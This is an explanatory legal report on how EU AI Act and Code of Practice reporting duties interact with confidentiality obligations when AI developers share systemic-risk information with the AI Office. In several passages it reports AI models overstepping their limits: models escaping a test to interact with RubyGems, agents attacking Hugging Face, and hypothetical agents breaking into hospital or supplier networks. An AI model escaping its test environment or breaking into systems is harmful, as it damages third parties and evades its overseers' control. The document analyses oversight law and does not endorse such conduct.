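# Confidentiality conflicts when AI developers must share systemic-risk information with regulators

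## Who holds information about systemic risk, and why is it secret?

Confidentiality conflicts arise when a public authority needs information that an AI company holds about the dangers of its own model, and the company has a reason or a duty to keep that information private. The companies are the few that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the European Union, the authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires the companies to test their models for grave risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Much of the evidence is in internal documents. Contracts limit what the companies may share, and the companies often have commercial reasons not to share the rest.

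### The models and the risks

Legal definitions determine which companies must share information, and about what. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online text of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

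Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen plausibly poses such a risk. In practice, the line depends on how much computation went into training. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), which already covered GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

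The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 by which providers can show that they comply with the Act, is more concrete. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious actors to design or acquire.
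- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta announced it would, is still bound by the Act.

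A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses leave no victims or physical damage, so the developer may be the only party that knows about them.

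### What the AI Office cannot see for itself

The AI Office has no legal identity separate from the Commission, so a demand from the Office is a demand from the Commission. The Office depends heavily on the companies it supervises for information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this an information asymmetry. A developer knows what is in its training data, what safety problems its staff encountered and how its models scored on internal tests, while outsiders often know none of this.

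A developer's test results are hard for outsiders to reproduce. The developer can examine a version of its model with few or no safeguards and can read the model's intermediate reasoning. Samwald and colleagues say an adequate evaluation includes this access where appropriate, and they consider at least 20 business days suitable for most tests. Users of the finished product can examine the model only with its safeguards on. A regulator also cannot readily build a copy to experiment with, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

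Incident logs pose a different problem because they can disappear. The signatories of the Code acknowledge that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it before learning that anything went wrong. An investigator who arrives later can therefore find only what the developer chose to record.

Training details matter because they shape what a model knows. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers prevented a model from learning dangerous information about biological threats by filtering its training data. A regulator who does not know what the data included, or what the developer removed, lacks one of the better clues to what the model might be able to do.

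The gap is probably widest for models that nobody outside the company has used. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research or development before release. The Code narrows the gap somewhat, since its signatories accept that they should also assess risks during development. But a regulator would still need to learn about such a model from the company that built it.

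*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) observed that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered. This was still largely true in May 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been able to test Mythos directly.

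Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel answers. It issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by Euronews, adds that the Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about two hacking incidents insufficient. The new power narrows the information gap, but the Office must identify the information it wants in each request, so it can hardly ask for a test result or a near miss that it doesn't know about.

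### Four reasons for secrecy

Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their training data, such as protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. They also warn that secrecy can hide bad practice, such as using unlicensed copyrighted material. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a refusal is justified or merely convenient. It helps to ask whose interest the secrecy protects and who could lift it.

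The most familiar reason for secrecy is to protect the developer's own trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that the developer takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For example, if a company finds a new model architecture that delivers the same performance with half the computation, a rival that reads the description can skip the research. Because the secret belongs to the developer, it can choose to give the description to the AI Office, license it to a partner or publish it, and it bears any resulting loss.

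Promises to other people work differently. A developer's records contain material that belongs to its customers, its suppliers and the outside specialists who test its models. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026 it made 30-day data retention compulsory, to help it detect attempts to get round the safeguards, as Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* notes. Records of this sort could easily include a bank's source code or a law firm's draft contract. If the developer has promised the bank confidentiality, its own willingness to share settles nothing, because the promise exists for the bank's benefit and only the bank can release the developer from it. (Whether a legal duty to report overrides the promise is a separate question.)

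Developers and outside evaluators can owe each other confidentiality. Under the Code, an evaluator who needs commercially confidential information must first agree to protect it. The developer passes on an evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluator keeps control over publication of the findings. The developer helped write most of these contracts, so a promise it cannot now waive may have been broader than necessary.

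Some information is kept secret because it would be dangerous in the wrong hands, whoever owns it. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, would help an attacker even if every company concerned agreed to its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government believed it knew of such a method for Fable 5. Anthropic considered the weakness minor because it had seen the technique expose only a few simple, already known software flaws. A more general bypass would be more serious, and publishing the steps before the developer had fixed the fault would invite people to use them. The risk of sharing such details depends on who receives them, how securely the recipients store them and whether the fault still exists.

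The same episode is an example of a restriction imposed by another government. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

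Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos only at the start of that month, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) did not appear until September. The American order restricted the models, not documents about them, but the Code provides for a similar restriction on documents by letting a signatory redact its risk report to the AI Office where national security laws require it. Neither the developer nor the Commission can lift such restrictions. They may not even learn the reasons for them, since the letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the security concern.

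A single document can raise all of these problems. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, the developer's report might describe an unpublished training technique, name a customer, set out the steps of the attack and mention something that a government has classified. A claim that the whole report is confidential would be too broad to assess. It is more useful to ask, for each passage, which reason for secrecy applies and who would have to agree before the developer shared it.

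### Regulator, rivals and public

The case for secrecy also depends on who will read the information. A regulator does not sell models, and the AI Act binds it to confidentiality, so the fear that a competitor will copy an architecture is a weak reason to withhold it from the AI Office. Some risk of a leak remains. In May 2026, journalists asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards for the model access it hoped to obtain, since that access might itself become a security risk. According to The Decoder, the Commission's spokesman gave no specifics. The risk of a leak is a reason to store the information more securely, let fewer people read it, and perhaps inspect it on the developer's premises, but it does not obviously justify withholding the information.

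Developers need to protect their trade secrets from other developers, who are also best placed to repair the same fault in their own models. The Code reflects this, since a near miss involving a "similar model" can oblige a signatory to update its own risk report. That provision has little effect if the signatory never hears of its rival's near miss. A warning could often describe the failure well enough for others to test for it without revealing the architecture, and the Code's signatories do contemplate agreements among themselves to share risk information.

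The danger of helping attackers is the strongest reason to withhold information from the public, because nobody can control who reads a published report. Yet the public has interests that a regulator may not fully represent. In August 2026, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies because they had not published summaries of their training data. Copyright holders need these summaries to find out whether a developer used their work. The public receives much less information about systemic risk than the regulator does. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. CSET criticised this arrangement for limiting outside scrutiny.

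Companies already choose at times to tell regulators before the public. At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them "bilaterally" about their hacking incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Telling regulators first is defensible while a fault can still be exploited. A company that cites the danger of publication has therefore given no reason to withhold the same facts from the AI Office.

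Government restrictions may limit access to information by nationality rather than by need. As written, the American order of June 2026 would have let a US citizen working for a rival developer use Mythos 5, but barred an EU official responsible for assessing its risks.

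## What must a developer tell the EU AI Office, and what may it leave out?

The AI Act and the voluntary Code of Practice together determine what the AI Office learns from developers. The Act is binding, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks it, but the Code contains most of the detail about what to report and when. They differ most when a developer finds a serious risk in its own model before anyone has come to harm. The Act requires the developer to assess and reduce the risk, but only the Code requires it to tell the AI Office before the Office asks.

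### What the Act requires

The earliest duty is to notify the Commission that the model exists. Article 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a provider to do this within two weeks of a model becoming capable enough to count as a systemic-risk model, or of learning that it will. The law presumes a model is that capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so notice can fall due before training ends. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission learns little from it about specific dangers. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and that the Commission publishes a list of the models that do.

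Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed. For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also describe the evaluations in detail, along with any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Under Article 53, the provider has to submit this documentation only on request, even if a test goes badly.

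Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Only the last duty expressly requires them to send information to the AI Office. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Article as requiring providers to report the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

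The Commission must request any other information it wants, and Article 91 lets it demand whatever documents and information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. To do so, it may demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

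Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that those requests, in August 2026, were headed "Simple request for information". The heading could mislead, because a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a finished product, according to Mondaq. Article 91, which covers models, did not give providers that choice when legislators adopted it in 2024.

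### A known risk before any harm

Suppose a developer's tests show in March that its next model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the company plans to release the model in June. It has already given notice under Article 52, which does not require it to include the test result. Article 53 requires the company to record the result in its technical documentation, and Article 55 requires it to assess the danger and reduce it, perhaps by filtering the model's answers. The duty to report serious incidents does not apply because it covers only incidents that have led to harm. On the Act's wording, the company can lawfully stay silent about the result until the Commission requests it, provided it assesses and reduces the risk.

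Article 55 arguably creates a wider duty. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. To show that it has mitigated its risks, a company would probably have to describe them. But the provision sets no date and does not require a particular document. It concerns the adequacy of the company's methods, so a company could plausibly satisfy it with a general account that omits the March result.

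Article 20 of the Act does require some providers to volunteer a risk. If the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, learns that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, contains no equivalent duty, which makes it harder to argue that it implies one.

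### The documents a signatory must send

The Code largely fills this gap for the companies that have accepted it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains all the reporting measures described here. Samwald and colleagues set out five kinds of document, each with its own rule about what a company may remove.

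| Document | Content | Deadline | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | The company's general plan: what level of risk it accepts, who is responsible, and when it expects a model to exceed the highest risk level reached so far | Within five business days of internal approval, which must come at least two weeks before release | Nothing; the AI Office gets unredacted access |
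| Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | The model's design, uses, test results and safeguards, and why the company considers the risks acceptable | By the time of release; updates within five business days of internal approval | Only what national security laws require the company to redact |
| Outside evaluators' reports (Measure 7.4) | Available findings of independent external evaluators and security reviewers | With the Model Report | Whatever existing confidentiality obligations protect; evaluators also control publication |
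| Serious incident reports (Measures 9.2 and 9.3) | What happened, who suffered harm, the model's part in it, the response and, later, the cause | First report within 2 to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | What other EU law requires the company to redact |
| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level results of the risk assessment, and the safeguards | None fixed; due only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

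In the pathogen example, a signatory would have to disclose the March result in its Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a company that sent only its reassuring results would break its commitment. In the report, the company must also explain how it ran and scored the tests, compare the risks with and without safeguards, justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

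The Model Report has no exception for trade secrets. Signatories must summarise any new architecture that materially improves performance or computing efficiency, and describe any scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's size or training and its performance) that suggest new ways to improve models. Both would be useful to competitors. The Code relies on the confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the Act (discussed in a later section) to protect the information once the AI Office has it.

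A developer can protect its secrets more effectively by limiting detail than by redacting text. The Model Report needs only a "high-level description" of the architecture, the training method and the data. The developer keeps the detailed description of the architecture on file until the Office requests it. From each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, plus any that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and must provide more if the Office asks. A vague paragraph therefore breaks no rule on redaction, and its omissions are harder to spot than a blacked-out passage because an official has to notice what a fuller account would have contained.

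Timing limits the report's usefulness too. The Office may not receive it until the day the company places the model on the market, and the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days later. It must still supply an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results can therefore arrive about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

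The national security exception covers any national security law that binds the signatory, including American law. This matters because most of the leading developers are American. The exception for incident reports covers only redactions that "other Union law" requires, such as data protection rules. On that wording, a secret American order could justify omitting information from a Model Report but not from a serious incident report, so a company subject to such an order might have to break one rule or the other. Measure 7.4, on outside evaluators' reports, is the only one of these rules that lets a developer withhold information from the Office because of existing confidentiality obligations.

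### When an incident starts the clock

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" leaves room for argument about days and weeks. The Code replaces it with fixed limits for the first report, which depend on the harm:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
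- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. A company that monitors its model badly can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report problems. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, although the Code allows for "exceptional circumstances".

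The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. An analysis of the cause (what the model produced, which inputs it received and which safeguards failed) may follow in the updates that the company must send at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report must cover everything and is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks, so a slow repair postpones the full explanation. If the company does not yet know something, it must record the gap in its report.

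In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Under the Code, and according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. actlegal compares this to data protection law, where a company that reports a breach is not automatically penalised, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, it does not bar the Office or a victim's lawyers from using the facts in a report.

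The Code's five-day category covers more events than the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not list a break-in as a harm in itself. If an AI agent enters another company's servers, reads some files and leaves without doing damage, the Code clearly requires the provider to report a serious case. Under the Act alone, the provider could argue that no listed harm occurred.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* observes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI submitted no formal report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI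 models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but it expressly leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models.

### Where near misses enter

Suppose a model under test obtains working passwords for a hospital's network, but an engineer happens to end the test before the model uses them, and nobody is harmed. The Act does not mention near misses, so the company owes no incident report under Article 55. The Code mentions them in four places, but none of these requires a near-miss report with its own deadline.

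A signatory must take near misses into account when it lists possible systemic risks. If a near miss with its own model or a similar one suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its Framework. It must also update the Model Report if the near miss gives it reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined". If a serious incident later occurs, the company's report on it should include any connected patterns that monitoring had revealed, and the Code suggests including data on earlier near misses.

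In the hospital example, the AI Office learns about the passwords mainly if the company decides that the episode weakens its safety case. The company could reasonably decide that it doesn't, since the engineer stopped the test, but it could also decide this because an update would be embarrassing. The Office could not tell these cases apart, because it would receive no update in either. If the company does decide to update, it need only finish within a "reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send the result.

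The regular update is a partial remedy. Signatories must send a new Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed. The list of required contents has no heading for near misses, but a near miss that changes the risk estimate ought to appear in the report. The Office could also demand near-miss records under Article 91, though it would have to ask for them as a class.

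### Companies that have not signed

Meta, the best-known company that has not signed the Code, must still notify the Commission of its models, provide technical documentation on request, report serious incidents and answer formal requests. It does not have to submit a Model Report, meet the Code's fixed incident deadlines or follow its provisions on near misses. Meta must instead show that its own methods of compliance are adequate. It could do that with a document much like a Model Report, but it could choose what to include and, to some extent, when to submit it.

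A developer that wants to disclose little therefore has some reason to stay outside the Code, but doing so brings uncertainty. It has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, whereas a signatory can point to a text that officials and companies both know. Using its own methods also gives the Commission an obvious reason to send it more questions. Signing does not guarantee safety from enforcement either, because under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

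### Models used only inside the company

The Act's reach is least certain for a model that a company never releases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but lawyers disagree about how much this covers. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He considers it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. By contrast, Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

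The Commission has given two accounts of its position. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and mitigate risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face. One can reconcile the two statements if the company eventually sells the model, because the model's whole history then becomes relevant, but this is harder if the model is never released and never causes an incident. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying it to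 unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

A company that uses a finished model to write its own software, without offering the model to customers, is no longer just testing it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Since the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use "in the Union", a developer that ran such a model in its Paris office might owe the full set of duties. The argument would be much weaker if the developer ran the model only in San Francisco. It also rests partly on a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation of the Act but does not itself create duties.

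The Code covers internal models indirectly. Signatories undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life and to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot accept. However, the Model Report is due only at release, so a company need not submit one for a model it keeps internal. Information about that model may still appear in reports on related models that the company releases. A signatory must describe how it uses a released model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, outline the techniques it intends to use for further development over the next six months, and explain how more advanced models may differ from the present ones. In its Framework, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far. The AI Office could learn from these disclosures that a more capable model is coming or already exists, but the Code requires only high-level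 descriptions and estimates.

Incident reporting extends further than the Model Report because signatories commit to it "along the entire model lifecycle". A signatory whose unreleased model caused a serious breach would therefore find it hard to justify not reporting it on the grounds that the model was internal. The signatory could still dispute whether the Act, and not just the Code, required the report, and only a violation of the Act can lead to a fine.

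### The dispute over the drafts

The AI Office chose independent chairs to write the Code, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, while the final safety chapter has ten. Drafters can merge commitments without weakening them, so a change in method was probably more important than the lower count. The third draft left out key performance indicators, which are fixed measures the Office could have used to check a company's conduct, and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". Without those indicators, the Office depends more on each company's description of itself.

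When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it warned that requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and deploying models in Europe. Meta declined to sign and complained that the Code went beyond the Act. Google's concern has some basis in the text, since a summary of a more efficient architecture is commercially valuable even without the technical details, although the summary goes to the AI Office and not to rivals. On disclosure, Meta also has a point, because the duty to volunteer an identified risk comes from the Code and not from the wording of the Act. But the duty arguably fits the Act's purpose, since the Commission can hardly supervise the reduction of risks it doesn't know about.

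Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act made the opposite complaint when the final Code appeared, objecting that the drafters had removed public transparency at the last minute. The final wording partly supports them. The company initially decides whether a public summary is necessary, and it needs none for a model it considers similarly safe to an earlier one. Companies thus kept considerable control over what the public sees, but accepted that they cannot remove trade secrets from the Model Report.

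### Enforcement and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan reports that the maximum fine at that date was 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

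Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, fails to comply with a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation. A false answer is therefore riskier than withholding information the Commission has not requested. The Code has no fines of its own, so a signatory that left a bad test result out of its Model Report could be fined only if the Commission tied the omission to a breach of the Act, for instance by showing that the company had not properly assessed the risk. However, the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount of a fine.

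It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that these powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

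## Can a confidentiality contract hold back a report to the regulator?

The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information it must provide, but a customer may sue the developer for disclosing information it promised to keep secret. If the two obligations conflict, a duty imposed by law normally overrides a private promise. A contract is a more serious obstacle when the developer has only agreed to report under the voluntary Code, when a court outside the EU hears the dispute, or when the contract prevents the developer from receiving the information.

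### Why a legal duty normally prevails

Article 4 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943) makes it unlawful to disclose a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement without the holder's consent. The holder can sue to stop the disclosure or obtain compensation.

Several provisions of the directive leave room for disclosure to authorities. Article 1(2)(b) leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires trade secret holders to give authorities information for reasons of public interest. Article 3(2) treats a disclosure as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Under Article 5, courts must dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, or who was protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than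 the directive requires, but they cannot narrow Articles 3 and 5.

Article 3(2) is the most useful of these to a developer that holds other companies' secrets, because it isn't limited to those who control the secret. Article 1(2)(b) refers to "trade secret holders", which the directive defines as those who lawfully control the secret. If a developer stores a bank's source code, the bank arguably still controls it, so Article 1(2)(b) may not cover the developer.

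The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act qualifies as a legal requirement. Formal requests for information are just as binding. Under Article 91, as published online by the European Commission, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Neither article has an exception for confidentiality agreements.

However, the directive settles only the trade secret claim. Recital 18 treats disclosures required by law as lawful "for the purposes of this Directive", and recital 39 leaves contract law unaffected. A customer could accept that a report was lawful under the directive and still sue for breach of contract. The customer would probably lose in an EU court, because a promise to break the law is generally unenforceable under national laws. The German Civil Code, for example, voids agreements that violate a statutory prohibition, and the French Civil Code forbids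 agreements that depart from laws on public policy. A court can often disregard only the offending part of a contract and enforce the rest, which would still protect the customer's secrets from everyone except the authority.

The developer may disclose only what the reporting duty requires. If a report has to explain how an attack unfolded, the developer can pass on the relevant log entries, but not a customer's price list in the same file.

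Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, is less optimistic in *Secrecy Without Oversight*. He argues that Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, lets companies obstruct regulators merely by claiming that something is secret, because the Act has no procedure for resolving such disputes. He is probably right that this could cause delays. But Article 78, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect the secrets they obtain. It gives providers no right to withhold information. *Article 55* extends that protection to trade secrets obtained under that article, which presupposes that the authority receives them.

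Gauci also cites a judgment that undercuts the tactic he describes. In C-203/22, a 2025 case about a credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or a court, not the company, must decide whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. The case concerned an individual's right to an explanation under data protection law, so it supports the AI Office only by analogy.

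### Promises made under the Code

The developer's position is weaker if its only duty to report comes from the Code. If it promised a customer secrecy in January and signed the Code in July, its signature does not normally release it from the earlier promise.

Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive also covers disclosures that the law "allows", but a signatory would have a weak argument that the Act allows disclosures under the Code because it provides for codes of practice. If a general freedom to speak to regulators were enough, Article 4 would give little protection against disclosure to them. Recital 18's examples are the information rights of workers' representatives and audits required by statute, which both rest on specific legal provisions.

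A contractual exception for disclosures "required by law" therefore covers a report of an incident that meets the Act's definition. It probably doesn't cover disclosures that only the Code requires, such as a report of a risk that has not yet caused harm or of a break-in that caused none of the harms the Act lists.

Recital (d) of the Code addresses the conflict but leaves much of it unresolved. Samwald and colleagues write that confidentiality obligations "are preserved to the extent required by Union law". A customer would stress "preserved", while the AI Office would stress the condition that follows. EU law requires courts to protect trade secrets against disclosure in breach of a confidentiality agreement, but it does not require every private promise of secrecy to be preserved. The recital therefore arguably preserves a customer's contract if the information is a trade secret and no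 law requires or allows its disclosure.

It does less for information that a customer has merely marked "confidential". A customer's source code usually meets the definition of a trade secret, but the time an attack began may not.

Measure 7.4 of the Code is more specific. Its exception for outside evaluators' reports expressly protects "existing confidentiality (including commercial confidentiality) obligations". Since the drafters wrote this exception into one measure, they probably did not mean it to apply to the rest of the Model Report. Recital (d) explains the Code's commitments and would be a poor basis for adding the exception elsewhere.

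The word "existing" is ambiguous because the measure gives no date by which the confidentiality obligation must exist. If it only has to exist when the developer submits the Model Report, a developer could join the Code, sign a new secrecy agreement with an evaluator and then rely on it. Because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, the AI Office could reasonably reject an agreement made to keep findings from it. The exception covers evaluators' reports, but it is unclear whether it covers their results. Measure 7.3 separately requires developers to disclose all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with no exception for contracts. A developer might therefore be entitled to withhold an evaluator's written report but still have to disclose the score.

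### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company builds an AI agent on a developer's model. The agent breaks into a supplier's network and switches off the refrigeration in a warehouse, ruining several million euros' worth of medicines. On a Wednesday, the developer learns of its model's involvement from logs that the logistics company has shared in confidence. The loss probably counts as serious harm to property, which Article 55 requires the developer to report. The developer has signed the Code, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

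The contract could require absolute secrecy, it could include a compelled-disclosure clause, which permits disclosure where the law requires it, or it could permit such disclosure only after the developer gives the customer ten business days' notice. The table gives the likely outcome in an EU court for this incident and three variations on it.

| Situation | Absolute secrecy | Exception for disclosure required by law | Same exception, after ten business days' notice |
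|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that ruins the medicines | Developer must report despite the clause | Clause permits the report | Developer must probably report before the notice expires |
| Break-in that causes no harm listed in the Act | Clause probably binds the developer | Exception probably does not apply | Exception probably does not apply |
| Danger found before any harm | Clause probably binds the developer | Exception probably does not apply | Exception probably does not apply |
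| Formal request for the logs | Developer must answer despite the clause | Clause permits the answer | Developer must answer by the Commission's deadline |

Even the absolute clause should not stop the developer from reporting the warehouse attack, because the customer could hardly recover damages for a disclosure that the law required. The compelled-disclosure clause is still better for the developer, which would not have to ask a court to disregard a clause. How much it protects the developer depends on its wording. An exception for disclosures required by "the laws of California" might not cover a duty under EU law, whereas "any applicable law or regulatory request" probably would.

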